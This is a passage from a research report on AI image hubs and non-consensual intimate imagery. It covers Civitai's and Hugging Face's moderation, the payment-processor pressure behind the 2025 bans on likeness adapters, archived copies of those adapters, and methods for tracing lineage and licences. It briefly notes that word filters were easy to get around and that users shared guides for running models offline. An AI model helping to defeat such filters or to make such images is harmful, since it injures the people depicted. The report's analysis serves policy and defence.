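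Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive on 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its study. She asked what review an image-editing Space went through before the public could use it, how the company responded to prompts that broke its rules, and what extra protection it had against sexual content involving minors. She also asked how many tools capable of making NCII the company had identified and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against.

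In the letter, the senator asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, and which specific technical limitations had prevented it. The senator also asked how responsibility was divided among Hugging Face, the operator of a Space, the developer of the model and any outside service. This is the hardest question for a hub of this kind, because each party can assume that another is responsible for the filter. The senator also asked how people could report that a tool on the site had been used to make intimate images of them.

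Hassan asked for answers by 20 August, but the letter was not a legal order. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published a reply or a timetable for closing the gap it acknowledged.

*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the communications regulator Arcom. None of them has announced a result. The EU ban on systems that make such images took effect later, on 2 December (Euronews, *UE : l'interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur*, 2026), so a regulator that takes up the case now has a more specific rule to apply than it had in July.

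### Civitai's generator

Civitai controls its own generator, so it has never had to check other people's programs, but it still developed its filters mainly in response to outside pressure. In December 2023 the cloud company OctoML was running the generator on Amazon's servers. Citing leaked messages and other material, 404 Media reported that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". Users were also making sexual images of real people.

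Civitai added two controls on the day the investigation appeared. One blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. When 404 Media tested this filter that week, it blocked sexual requests naming Taylor Swift or Miley Cyrus, but the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities. Such a filter protects only the people on its list, and users can get around it by using sexual terms it doesn't include.

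The other control was the file that Civitai automatically added to prompts with a mature theme to steer the model away from depicting children. By that evening Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images, according to an archived copy of its page. Civitai said the file prevented such images or pushed the model away from them as far as the technology allowed. The file changed what the model was likely to produce but didn't check the result, so a separate classifier on the finished images would have been needed to catch the failures.

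OctoML then added its own output filter, which blocked even a plain request for a nude woman. A Civitai community manager warned users that the filter would probably block harmless pictures too, and Civitai encouraged them to complain to OctoML. Soon afterwards, OctoML ended the relationship. Civitai was already looking for another supplier and told users that adult generation might return within a day. A company that supplies computing can therefore impose a strict filter quickly, but the effect may last only until the hub finds a replacement.

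At the start of 2025, the word filters were still easy to get around, and Civitai's detectors for minors and sexual content often made mistakes on the generator's images. Payment companies were also pushing the site to restrict more kinds of content. 404 Media reported new bans on depictions of incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions. Most of these rules also apply to invented people, so the generator now has to enforce many restrictions unrelated to consent.

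Civitai has since added detection of real people and models that interpret images. Its 2025 ban on depicting real people also makes it simpler to decide when to refuse a request. In 2023 the filter had to find both a name and a sexual term, but under the ban a recognised name is enough, although cases involving private people are still difficult.

On civitai.com, where the generator blocks adult content, Civitai's output check can reject a nude image without working out who it shows. On civitai.red, the check has to distinguish real people from invented ones, and an error could produce NCII. Outside testing would therefore be most useful on civitai.red, but no independent group appears to have published a test of the present filters there, and Civitai has given no error rates for them.

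### Editors that need no adapter

A current image editor can work from a single photograph of a person without a likeness adapter, because the face is already in the picture and the model only has to change the rest. The models that complied in AI Forensics' test were general-purpose editors used without any adapter.

The problem extends beyond hubs to app stores. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported research showing that most AI face-swapping apps in Apple's and Google's stores could make deepfake nudes. The companies deleted 43 apps after the report. An app with an ordinary purpose can evidently pass a store's review even though its generator can be abused.

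Hubs still need rules for specialised tools. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes tools on Hugging Face that were explicitly intended for making fake nudes of senior American political figures, including sitting members of Congress. A moderator can find many such tools by searching for names, and can remove them without affecting lawful users. This search would miss a general editor, because its page names no victim and its description may mention only backgrounds and old photographs.

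A hub that refuses to combine face adapters with sexual ones would therefore not stop any request that an unmodified editor can carry out. Its generator should apply the same input and output checks whether or not the user has loaded an adapter. For an editor, the most useful single check is probably to run the comparison from AI Forensics' prototype on every result before the user sees it. If the picture has become sexual and the face still matches the one in the uploaded image, the generator should withhold the result, even if the hub has approved the model for ordinary work.

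## The 2025 bans on likeness adapters and what followed

A hub that blocks a likeness adapter in its generator can still offer the file for download. In May 2025 Civitai stopped offering such downloads and removed at least 50,000 models of real people. Tensor.Art restricted celebrity models in July, while Hugging Face kept its existing rules. Civitai's removal is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when a large hub deletes a whole category of adapters. Its effects are hard to isolate because Civitai lost the ability to take card payments in the same week, but journalists and researchers tracked some of the files.

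### How the bans came about

Civitai (2025) said that October that payment processors had told it in January to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tried a compromise in April. It banned incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, as well as pictures of guns pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It kept the models of real people but stopped paying for them and made them harder to find.

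The processor left anyway. On 20 May Civitai warned users that card payments would end on 23 May, but the processor withdrew on 22 May without warning, according to an update to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Civitai announced its ban on models and images of real people the same day. This was too late to keep the old processor, but Civitai described the ban as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the removals that week.

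The announcement also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which the US president had signed that week. Neither law required a hub to remove an adapter for clothed portraits of an actress, so pressure from payment processors explains the ban better than the laws do. But the laws may have made the processors more nervous.

Many of Civitai's model makers then moved to Tensor.Art, which had a feature for importing models from Civitai. On 11 July, seven weeks after Civitai's ban, Tensor.Art announced that it would restrict pornographic and celebrity models within 72 hours and switch off the import feature. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, Tensor.Art blamed "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities" and said the import feature had drawn it into the controversy over real people on Civitai. It called the restrictions temporary. Later in 2025,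 Tensor.Art reportedly made its main site entirely safe for work and sent adult creators to a separate paid platform.

### Why payment companies could force the change

When someone buys Buzz with a card, the money passes through a processor and a bank that has a contract with a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network writes the rules and can fine the bank if a merchant breaks them. The bank and the processor therefore vet each merchant and can drop one whose business worries them, even without proof that it broke any law.

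Mastercard's 2021 rules for adult sites require documented consent from the people depicted and checks on their age and identity. A hub that hosts face adapters made by strangers could not meet those requirements for the images people generate with them. Neither Civitai nor its payment processor has published the exact rule at issue, so it isn't clear whether Mastercard's rules contributed to the ban.

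Payment processors label a merchant "high risk" if they expect unusual numbers of disputed payments, fines or bad publicity. Such merchants pay higher fees, and fewer processors will take them. Civitai complained that some payment companies apply the label to generative-AI sites that allow users' mature content, even when the content is legal and moderated. Processors that specialise in high-risk merchants also turned Civitai down, which it attributed to "the very nature of open AI model sharing". Processors can't check what people will make at home with a downloaded adapter the way they can check the videos on a pornography site.

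Journalists had been reporting on the problem since 2023. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* described a site where users could browse thousands of pornographic models trained on pictures of real people, taken without their consent. That coverage led to filters on the generator and caused Civitai to lose a computing supplier, but the site could look for another, and its customers stayed. The likeness models remained available for download.

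Civitai had changed payment processors before, moving to Paddle in August 2024 (Civitai's *Paddle*, 2024). In May 2025 it had no replacement ready, and the number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. This also affected creators, because Civitai set each month's pool for paying them from the previous month's revenue. No newspaper article could do comparable damage directly, but the articles may have had an indirect effect, since a processor that fears bad publicity presumably reads them. 404 Media counts its own reporting among the pressures on Civitai.

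### How Civitai regained card payments

Card payments returned in October 2025, nearly five months after they stopped, but only on Civitai Green, a separate site that had begun in August as a filtered view of the main site without sexual content. Civitai gave Green its own currency and creator program, and the payment company Stripe agreed to process its card payments. The main site kept its adult material and remained without card payments.

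Civitai also stopped users from spending Blue Buzz, a credit they earn for free, on adult images. It said payment processors required this, and that people had used free credits to test harmful requests against its filters. Users could still train adapters with Blue Buzz, because Civitai classed training as work-safe. That classification may satisfy processors, but it offers people limited protection, since an adapter trained on ordinary portraits can later produce sexual images.

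Civitai has given two explanations for Stripe's decision. In November 2025, *From Regex to Real-Time* credited the company's moderation system, which showed compliance staff how much control the company had. The October post emphasized that the new site had no sexual content, which the processors had demanded that Civitai remove. Both explanations may be true. But the likeness ban can't have been enough on its own, because card payments had not returned after it took effect in May.

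Civitai has been split since April 2026 into a work-safe site, civitai.com, and an adult site, civitai.red, which takes only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026). The two sites have separate terms of service but share the same model files, so the split separates payments and sample images much more than it separates the adapters.

According to Releasebot, Civitai dropped the rule against sexual content showing people in a mind-altered state from civitai.red's terms in September 2026, but kept its bans on drugs in sexual content and on non-consent. The dropped rule closely resembles one Civitai adopted in April 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Civitai's summary of the revision didn't mention real people, so the likeness ban presumably still applies there. But a rule that a hub adopts only to satisfy a card company may not last once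 the hub stops taking cards.

### Where the files went

Users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first told them that payment companies wanted changes. The effort grew after the likeness ban, but Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than the archivists expected. One of them told 404 Media that there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". In a Telegram channel for making NCII, members urged each other to download what they could and complained that models had already gone. One member, a prolific maker of such images, reported being badly affected by the removals.

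Civitai's policy gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their own files, which did little harm because the maker of an adapter usually has a copy. The earlier warning about payment companies did more harm because it gave archivists a few weeks to download files while all of them were still public. A hub planning a similar removal should disable downloads before announcing the rule.

By July the archivists had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. They gave the pages names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching there for a celebrity. They built a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's old name, former Civitai address or file hash and get sample images and links to one or more copies on Hugging Face. 404 Media found the 5,000 by checking that website against a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, who had recorded each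 model's name and hash. The count therefore includes only files that the archivists had indexed.

Hugging Face already hosted likeness models, and was failing to police them, before Civitai's ban added more. Hawkins and colleagues had found 197 there by then. In July 2025, Transformer reported one for sexual images of an actress made to look like a teenager. It had been online for almost five months, so it was there well before Civitai changed its rules.

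#### What Hugging Face removed

Transformer asked Hugging Face about the files in July 2025, more than a week after 404 Media's report, and sent it a list of links. By 24 July the company had removed only some of the models on the list and had not banned the accounts behind them. A short further search found that the same people had posted many more models for making sexual images of celebrities and influencers.

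A few users appeared to have uploaded much of the pornographic celebrity material, and one of them mentioned the archive project in a public profile. Hugging Face would not have needed a new detection system to review everything those users had posted. A company spokesperson told Transformer that staff were always working to identify material that broke the guidelines, and invited people to report it.

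Transformer checked again in June 2026. The model of the teenage-looking actress was gone, as was some or all of the material from the users Transformer had identified a year earlier, but most of those users still had accounts. Another user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. Adapters for making sexual images of well-known entertainers were also still available, and none of the files Transformer described had an age check. Hugging Face did not respond before publication.

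Payment pressure gives Hugging Face little reason to act faster. Its revenue was running at $100 million a year by June 2026, and likeness adapters contribute almost nothing to that. There is no public sign that a card company has threatened to cut it off over them. Tensor.Art, which depended on card payments much as Civitai did, stopped being an alternative host for the same files within two months, and the archive ended up on Hugging Face.

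#### Old material on Civitai

In January 2026 *MIT Technology Review*, reporting on the bounty study by Ghosh and colleagues, found that some material from before the ban was still live on Civitai itself. Bounty entries can contain likeness files, and a sweep that covers only the model catalogue will miss them. Any count of what the ban removed should include old bounties and their entries.

#### Forums and home-made adapters

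Cui and colleagues found that users of one 4chan board were sharing links to explicit adapters of hundreds of people by early 2026. Some of those adapters may predate the ban, but the board at least kept them in circulation.

There is also evidence that people are learning to make their own images in private. 4chan closed its "Adult Requests" board, one of the busiest places for trading synthetic NCII, in May 2026, the same month the platform duties of the Take It Down Act took effect. Open Measures, working with the non-profit American Sunlight Project, then monitored the site's Technology board for *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* (2026). Users there shared dozens of guides with links to models, adapters and instructions for running them offline. The guides rarely mentioned NCII, but people who wanted to make it regularly replied to them.

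A search for 41 terms related to AI image-making found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September, or about 320 a day. Many had nothing to do with NCII. The number of posts that also contained sexual terms often rose when the total did. The total increased in late June and peaked in early August, and new image models could explain part of that rise. The study also concerns a forum's closure and a law on images, a year after Civitai's ban. It therefore shows how users respond when a convenient service disappears, but it can't measure what they did in 2025.

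### Displacement or reduction

The 5,000 copies on Hugging Face are about 15% of the roughly 35,000 likeness models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. That baseline is too low for May 2025, however. Their count ended in December 2024, when users were adding almost 2,400 such models a month. Five more months at that rate would have brought the total to

34,439 + 5 × 2,400 ≈ 46,400

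This number is close to the 50,000 or more files that Civitai deleted, which suggests that the deletions covered most of the category. Within two months, the archivists had made about 10% of the files public again, taking 50,000 as the total.

Ten percent of the files could meet much more than 10% of the demand. Before the ban, the 100 most popular likeness models accounted for nearly a tenth of all the downloads, and an archivist short of time would have had good reason to save popular models first. Nobody has published a comparison of the saved and lost files. Earlier downloaders also have copies on private disks, which they can keep using whatever a hub does.

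The files that survived were also harder for a newcomer to find and use:

| | Civitai before the ban | Copies on Hugging Face in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a person's adapter | Search by name or tag on the site | Search by name on the archivists' separate website |
| Discovering adapters without looking for one | Tags and popularity figures | Little chance, because the pages had generic names |
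| Seeing what it produces | Sample images on the model's page | Sample images on the separate website |
| Reward for the maker | Downloads and prominence, and Buzz until April 2025 | None from the site |

Once someone determined to make NCII learns about the archive, finding an actress's adapter takes little more effort than it did before the ban. The ban makes a much larger difference to people who would have come across such an adapter while browsing. Direct links to Civitai's pages from forum posts and guides also stopped working. Therefore, not every copied file represents a user the ban failed to deter.

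Archived adapters also go out of date because they are tied to older base models. Their pictures will look increasingly poor beside those from newer models unless makers keep producing replacements, work that Civitai had rewarded with an audience. The ban's most lasting effect may be to cut off the supply of new likeness adapters, but no one has measured how many people still make them or where they share them.

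On this evidence, the ban probably reduced casual use of likeness adapters but did much less to stop committed users. The evidence gives little indication of the total amount of NCII, because someone who lost access to an adapter in 2025 could have switched to an image editor.

#### Data that would settle the question

Downloads would be a better measure than files. Civitai's likeness models had about 14.9 million downloads over the 26 months to December 2024, an average of roughly 573,000 a month. To match that, each of the 5,000 copies on Hugging Face would need

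573,000 / 5,000 ≈ 115 downloads a month

The true threshold is probably higher, because Civitai was growing and its average for the whole period understates the last few months. Hugging Face shows monthly downloads on its model pages, but one page can hold many adapters, so its internal logs would be more reliable. The company could use the hashes that Wagner and Cetinic recorded to find unaltered copies, then compare their downloads before and after the ban.

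Civitai's search logs would show how many visitors still looked for celebrities' names after May 2025 and how quickly they gave up. Researchers could measure new production by counting likeness adapters for base models that came out after the ban, since nobody could have made those adapters earlier. Helplines for victims could record, where they can tell, whether an image appears to come from an adapter or from an edited photograph. Without that record, a rise in editing could hide a fall in adapter use.

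Overall activity on Civitai is a poor measure of the bans' effect. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an article that a user posted on the site, compared the first four days of July 2025 with the same days in March to June and found 12% fewer published generations. It attributes the decline to the policy changes that began in April, but four days is a short sample, and the loss of card payments would have reduced generation even if every likeness adapter had stayed. Other changes complicate later comparisons. Civitai blocked British visitors on 24 July, and a few days later it removed Stability AI's core models from its generator because Stability AI had prohibited sexually explicit output (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025).

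### Whether payment companies should decide

A hub's users can't hold payment companies to account. Civitai's processor left a day before the date it had given, and Civitai's users had no way to appeal. Pressure from payment companies also affects lawful work. In 404 Media, Mike Stabile of the adult industry's trade association argues that exclusion from Stripe pushes sex workers towards services that take a much larger share of their income. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the FTC to investigate Mastercard over its treatment of sex workers. Games have come under similar pressure. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* connects a policy change at the games shop Steam with the demands on Civitai and Tensor.Art. Most of the removed games that 404 Media saw involved themes such as incest, though it couldn't establish whether Steam or the developers had taken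 them down.

But a payment company takes on legal and financial risk with each merchant and may decline to do so. In this case, its demand also led Civitai to remove the likeness adapters, which two years of reporting and the site's own rules had not achieved. Removing them was right whoever demanded it, because thousands of women had never agreed to the adapters that depicted them and had no more say over Civitai than its users had over the processor.

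That argument supports the likeness ban, but not the demand to remove adult content that Civitai says it received in January. A hub could have met that demand in full by removing nude art of invented characters while keeping every face adapter with modest sample images, including those that people were downloading to make NCII. A card company that cared mainly about consent would ask how a hub checks that the people depicted agreed, and would let it keep lawful adult material if the checks were good.

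Card networks could make their power more defensible by publishing the standard they apply to adapters, giving hubs written reasons and time to comply, and hearing appeals. They also have a practical reason to avoid blanket demands. Once a site has moved payments for its adult material to cryptocurrency, as Civitai has, a card company can influence that material only by threatening the work-safe site that the same business runs, and if the business had no such site, the card company would have no influence.

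## Recording an adapter's origin and its licence

When archivists copied Civitai's banned likeness adapters to Hugging Face in 2025, the files still worked but lost much of their history. A moderator who looked up the account behind a page might find an archivist instead of the adapter's maker. A proper record of origin, which most models on Hugging Face lack, would help a hub find files derived from a banned one, ask the banned file's maker about consent and see which licence applies.

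### What a record should hold

| Field | What it is for | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader, and the maker if different | Knowing whom to question or suspend | The hub knows the account; only the uploader can name another maker |
| Base model | Finding the licence and a generator that can load the file | Optional on Hugging Face; Civitai asks for it at upload |
| Parent adapters | Finding files that derive from a banned one | The uploader, if at all |
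| Training data and consent | Checking rights and permission | Optional on Hugging Face, with no standard field for consent |
| File hash | Recognising exact copies | The hub can calculate it |

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Uploaders had named a base model for 29.6% of them and a training dataset for 7.1%. According to *modelDNA* (2026), nobody verifies the base-model field, and Hugging Face once asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand. The number of models without these entries has probably grown, since the site had 3,265,679 models by 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026).

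Estimates of how many models have a description differ widely. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that 67% of 1.86 million models had a model card, the page where an uploader describes a model. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, report that over 60% have none. The two teams may have treated empty or automatic cards differently. In Laufer and colleagues' data, about 30% of the cards for derived models contain wording that marks them as automatically generated, so a card is weak evidence that anyone documented the training pictures.

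Horwitz and colleagues think that forcing makers to document their models is "doomed to fail", and compare the problem to programmers' neglect of documentation. Their argument is persuasive for long descriptions, but much less so for naming the base model, which an uploader can choose from a menu. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers could identify the base model for 98% of the adapters they examined on a large hub. Training software could also record the names of the base model and the parent adapter in the file. A hub could accept "unknown" for older files but keep those files out of its generator until someone supplies the missing information.

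For consent, the record should show who gave permission, for which uses, and whether the hub checked it.

A hash lets a user confirm that a download is the file the hub checked, which protects against later tampering but can't show that the original was harmless. Hubs should also refuse adapters in Python's pickle format, which can run a hidden program when someone opens the file. The safetensors format stores numbers and text without executable code.

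### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues used the declared links to draw family trees. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. The model with the most direct children on the site was FLUX.1 dev, an image generator whose licence restricts commercial use. A mistake about that licence could therefore affect a very large number of adapters.

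Image models have simpler lineages than language models. In Horwitz and colleagues' data, more than 96% of computer-vision models were one step away from their original base model, compared with 55% of language models. Merging was also about 35 times more common among language models. For most image adapters, a single correct base-model entry would therefore supply the main part of the lineage. Longer chains still matter to users, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of Hugging Face downloads went to models with at least two rounds of derivation.

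An adapter's record can also name a parent model that is now missing. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of 33,870 models named as parents, or nearly 5%, were no longer on the site. When Runway deleted its Stable Diffusion 1.5 page, 3,038 references to it stopped working. A hub that removes a model should leave a page with its name, hash, licence and reason for removal, but without the file, so that moderators can still find models derived from it.

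### Recovering lineage from the weights

When uploaders don't name the parent model, the weights can reveal it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) presents a method called MoTHer that first measures how far apart two models' weights are. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a parent and child tend to be close.

For LoRA, the method uses the rank of the difference between two models' weights to measure how closely they are related. Suppose one person merges a rank-8 adapter into a base model and another merges a rank-16 adapter into a separate copy. The merged models differ from the base by matrices of rank at most 8 and 16, respectively, but they can differ from each other by a matrix of rank 24. Both are therefore more closely related to the base than to each other.

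Distance doesn't show which model came first, so MoTHer uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a set of numbers has many extreme values. Kurtosis tends to fall as a model specialises in a narrow task, so the model with the higher value is probably the parent. An algorithm then joins all the models in a family using the links with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links whose direction conflicts with the kurtosis values.

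Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on groups of 105 image-recognition models they had trained. They counted a link as correct only if MoTHer also got its direction right. MoTHer recovered every link among models with LoRAs of varying ranks, and 96% when all the ranks were equal. In a group that mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning, it recovered 83%. Some of these models came from applying LoRA to a model that LoRA had already altered, which resembles building one adapter on another.

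Links between models were much harder to recover in real collections. In the 2025 study, MoTHer recovered only 51% of the links in a family of Stable Diffusion 2 models and 19% in a family of Llama language models. Horwitz and colleagues then built a method that also used upload dates, since the parent had appeared before its child in 99.73% of documented pairs. It treated duplicates and compressed copies as having no children, and took the parents of merged models from their model cards where possible. Its accuracy was 85% for Stable Diffusion, 80% for Llama and 79% for Qwen, another language-model family.

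Archiving would make dates less reliable as evidence of which adapter came first. If someone archives a banned adapter after others have built on it, the public copy will have a later date than the adapters derived from it.

A more basic problem is that these methods compare complete models, whereas a LoRA file contains only the matrices A and B. The shapes of those matrices can identify the general type of base model, but many fine-tuned versions of SDXL, for example, have identical shapes, so the hub may still need the uploader to say which version the adapter was for. Comparing matrix products, as a hub would do to catch re-uploads, might also reveal that one adapter began as another, but the lineage studies don't measure this.

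Tests on complete models can be very accurate when they only have to determine whether two models are related. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) perfectly separated related from independent models in their benchmarks, including GPT-2 models with a LoRA merged in, and correctly classified ten public Llama 2 models. For image generators, *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports robust results in distinguishing Stable Diffusion models tuned with LoRA from unrelated ones.

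Merged models need a different test because they have several parents. *modelDNA* estimates how much each parent contributed from samples of the weights, and its estimates matched the recipes of merges where those were public. A similar test might reveal a banned adapter merged into a full-size image model, though someone would have to show that it works on such files.

*modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake a lineage tool can make. A hub that filled in the parents of 1,000 models with 85% accuracy would get about 150 wrong. It should label these inferred links as estimates and let uploaders correct them. It could use the links to decide which files to inspect after a ban, but not as the sole reason for deleting a file.

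### Tracing an image to an adapter

A helpline or police force usually starts with a picture rather than an adapter. If someone made the picture with a hub's own generator, the hub's logs can identify the adapters used. The hub can also attach signed metadata, which records how the picture was made and carries a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes. The software writes this record, so loading an adapter doesn't affect it. But a screenshot won't contain the record, and someone who runs the model at home can use software that never writes it.

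A watermark is harder to lose because it is a hidden pattern in the picture itself. Developers can train a model to produce one, but an adapter might weaken it. In *AquaLoRA* (2024), a watermarked version of Stable Diffusion kept its watermark when combined with LCM-LoRA, an adapter that speeds up generation. Software read 97% of the hidden bits correctly, slightly more than without the adapter. This result is encouraging, but a test with one speed adapter is weak evidence that the watermark would survive a strong likeness or style adapter. Further training of the whole model destroyed the watermark but also damaged the model's original content.

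The adapter can carry the watermark instead. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) trains a style adapter and its watermark together, so that pictures made with the adapter carry a traceable mark. It reports almost perfect recovery of the mark from unedited pictures and better resistance to editing than the methods it was compared with. *LoRAGuard* (2025) tested whether someone could remove a mark from the adapter file. The mark survived further training on about ten pictures and remained detectable after the researchers zeroed up to 90% of the weights, even as picture quality fell.

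These watermarks suit artists who want credit for their adapters, but someone who trains an adapter to make NCII has no reason to add one. A hub could watermark every adapter trained on its own computers, which would cover services such as Civitai's Training Studio. It would first need to test what happens when users combine several watermarked adapters.

Without a watermark, investigators have to look for statistical traces in the picture. *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (2026) provides a dataset and a first method for telling which fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion made a picture. It suggests the traces may be easiest to find in areas with little texture. Identifying one version from a known collection is easier than finding an unknown adapter among hundreds of thousands.

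Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, describe a method that a regulator could use to check whether an online service is running the base model, as it claims, or a version with a LoRA added. They request 1,000 pictures from the service using the same prompt. For each picture, they estimate the number of independent ways in which the pictures most similar to it vary. They then compare the distribution of these estimates with the distribution for the base model.

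With five LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, covering subjects such as food and chest X-rays, the test ranked every altered model above every unaltered one (AUROC of 1). But at the fixed threshold it usually missed the food adapter, because that adapter's pictures resembled the base model's. Distinguishing the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family from unrelated models was harder, with an AUROC of 0.855.

The test also requires a lot of computation. For each prompt, Cheung and colleagues used 2.1 million pictures, in 2,100 sets of 1,000, to learn how the base model normally behaves. An auditor could manage that in a serious case against a service, and could reuse the results for the same prompt. But the test can't identify which adapter was used, and it doesn't work on a single picture found on a forum. There is currently no reliable way to identify the adapter behind such a picture unless the file still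 has metadata or a watermark.

### How a base model's licence affects an adapter

The base-model entry matters for a second reason, which is that it determines what people may do with the adapter. Developers of open models use several kinds of licence:

| | Permissive, such as Apache 2.0 | OpenRAIL, as on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL | FLUX.1 dev non-commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid generator | Allowed | Allowed | Needs a separate commercial licence |
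| Limits on use | None specific to AI | A fixed list of harmful uses, including harassment and the exploitation of minors | Non-commercial use only, and a list of prohibited uses |
| Terms for sharing a modified model | Keep the licence text and notices | Also pass on the use restrictions | Share it under the same non-commercial terms |

An OpenRAIL licence doesn't ban sexual pictures in general. An artist can use the model to make and sell nude drawings of invented adults, but the licence forbids using it to harass a real woman. A permissive licence has no such restriction, so only the law applies to that harassment.

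An adapter may not count as a modified model under copyright law, since a LoRA file contains none of the base model's original weights. But its maker accepted the base model's licence by using that model to train the adapter. Anyone who runs the adapter also needs the base model and has to follow its licence directly. An adapter's maker can therefore grant permissions only for their own work. Marking a FLUX.1 dev adapter "commercial use allowed" doesn't give anyone the right to run FLUX.1 dev in a paid service.

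### Where the terms disappear

Suppose an illustrator trains a watercolour adapter on FLUX.1 dev and shares it. The licence can disappear in stages:

1. On the upload form, she chooses the MIT licence, a short permissive one, because she is happy for anyone to use her work. The non-commercial condition is now missing from the adapter's page.
2. Another user merges the adapter into FLUX.1 dev and uploads the full-size result, keeping the MIT label and leaving the base-model field empty. People who download this file no longer need to visit the original model's page, where they would have seen its licence.
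3. A small company finds the merged model, reads "MIT" and puts it in a paid generator. It is now selling access to FLUX.1 dev without permission, perhaps without knowing it.

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a parent model and a model derived from it, and found that the two had different licences in 15% of them, or about 48,000 cases. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive or share-alike ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma bans sexually explicit uses and requires people to pass on its terms, but descendants of models under that licence were most often labelled Apache 2.0 or MIT. Some of these changes may be lawful, but an uploader can't remove a developer's conditions just by choosing a different licence from a menu.

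In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licences of popular Hugging Face models with those of the Python programs on GitHub that load them. The program's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a program. Only 0.4% of programs that used a model with an AI-specific licence, the group that includes OpenRAIL, kept a licence of that kind. Of programs that used a model with non-commercial terms, 6.7% kept such terms.

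The 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads AI licences. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that a program must include the model's original terms even if its own code has another licence. Replacing an AI licence with a permissive one accounted for 85% of the conflicts, and without that pattern the rate would be about 5%. Under a compatibility table from the European Commission, only 3.2% of the links conflict. Many of the programs may also just download the model from Hugging Face when they run, in which case a permissive licence on the program's code doesn't necessarily cover the model. The study is strong evidence that users of these programs won't see the model's terms, but weaker evidence that a third of developers have broken them.

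Even models labelled with permissive licences often lack the licence text or a copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 Hugging Face models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and found that only 3.2% included both. Among applications using the models that did, 5.75% kept the copyright notice. On GitHub, where programmers customarily put a licence file beside their code, 74.2% of applications had both the licence text and a copyright notice. The researchers suspect that Hugging Face's design contributes to the difference, because uploaders can select a licence label without adding the text.

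A hub could prevent much of this by having its upload form offer only licences compatible with the base model the uploader names, and attach the full text automatically. Jewitt and colleagues' prototype, LicenseRec, found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and programs. Such a tool can't help if the base-model entry is missing or false, or if the model's licence forbids the intended use, as with a paid service built on a non-commercial model.

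### Stability AI's policy change

Stability AI tested how far a base-model developer can control adapters after release when its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 July 2025. The policy prohibited sexually explicit content, including lawful depictions of sex between fictional adults. It applied to people who ran the weights themselves under the company's newer licences and to people who used the models through another site.

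Civitai complied the day before, removing Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and several other Stability AI models from its generator, along with 563 adapters, merges and other derivatives. It also took down images rated R or above that users had made with these models, and banned new ones. Uploaders had seven days to retrieve their images. The 563 derivatives stayed available for download, so people could still use them on their own computers to make images that the policy prohibited.

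Civitai said that Stability AI's policy did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The policy names the company's Non-Commercial Research, Community and Enterprise licences, but those two models were released under OpenRAIL licences, which have fixed lists of restrictions. A developer can tighten the rules for a released model if its licence refers to a policy that the developer can rewrite. If the restrictions are in the licence itself, people who already have the model can keep using it under those terms.

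The practical effect was small. The 563 derivatives were roughly 0.2% of the 231,000 or so models Civitai had that January, and the site said that few people had used them in the generator. Fewer than 6,000 of its more than 40 million images came down. Most sexual material on Civitai evidently came from other models. The change shows that a hub will apply a developer's terms to adapters in its generator, at least when it loses little by doing so.

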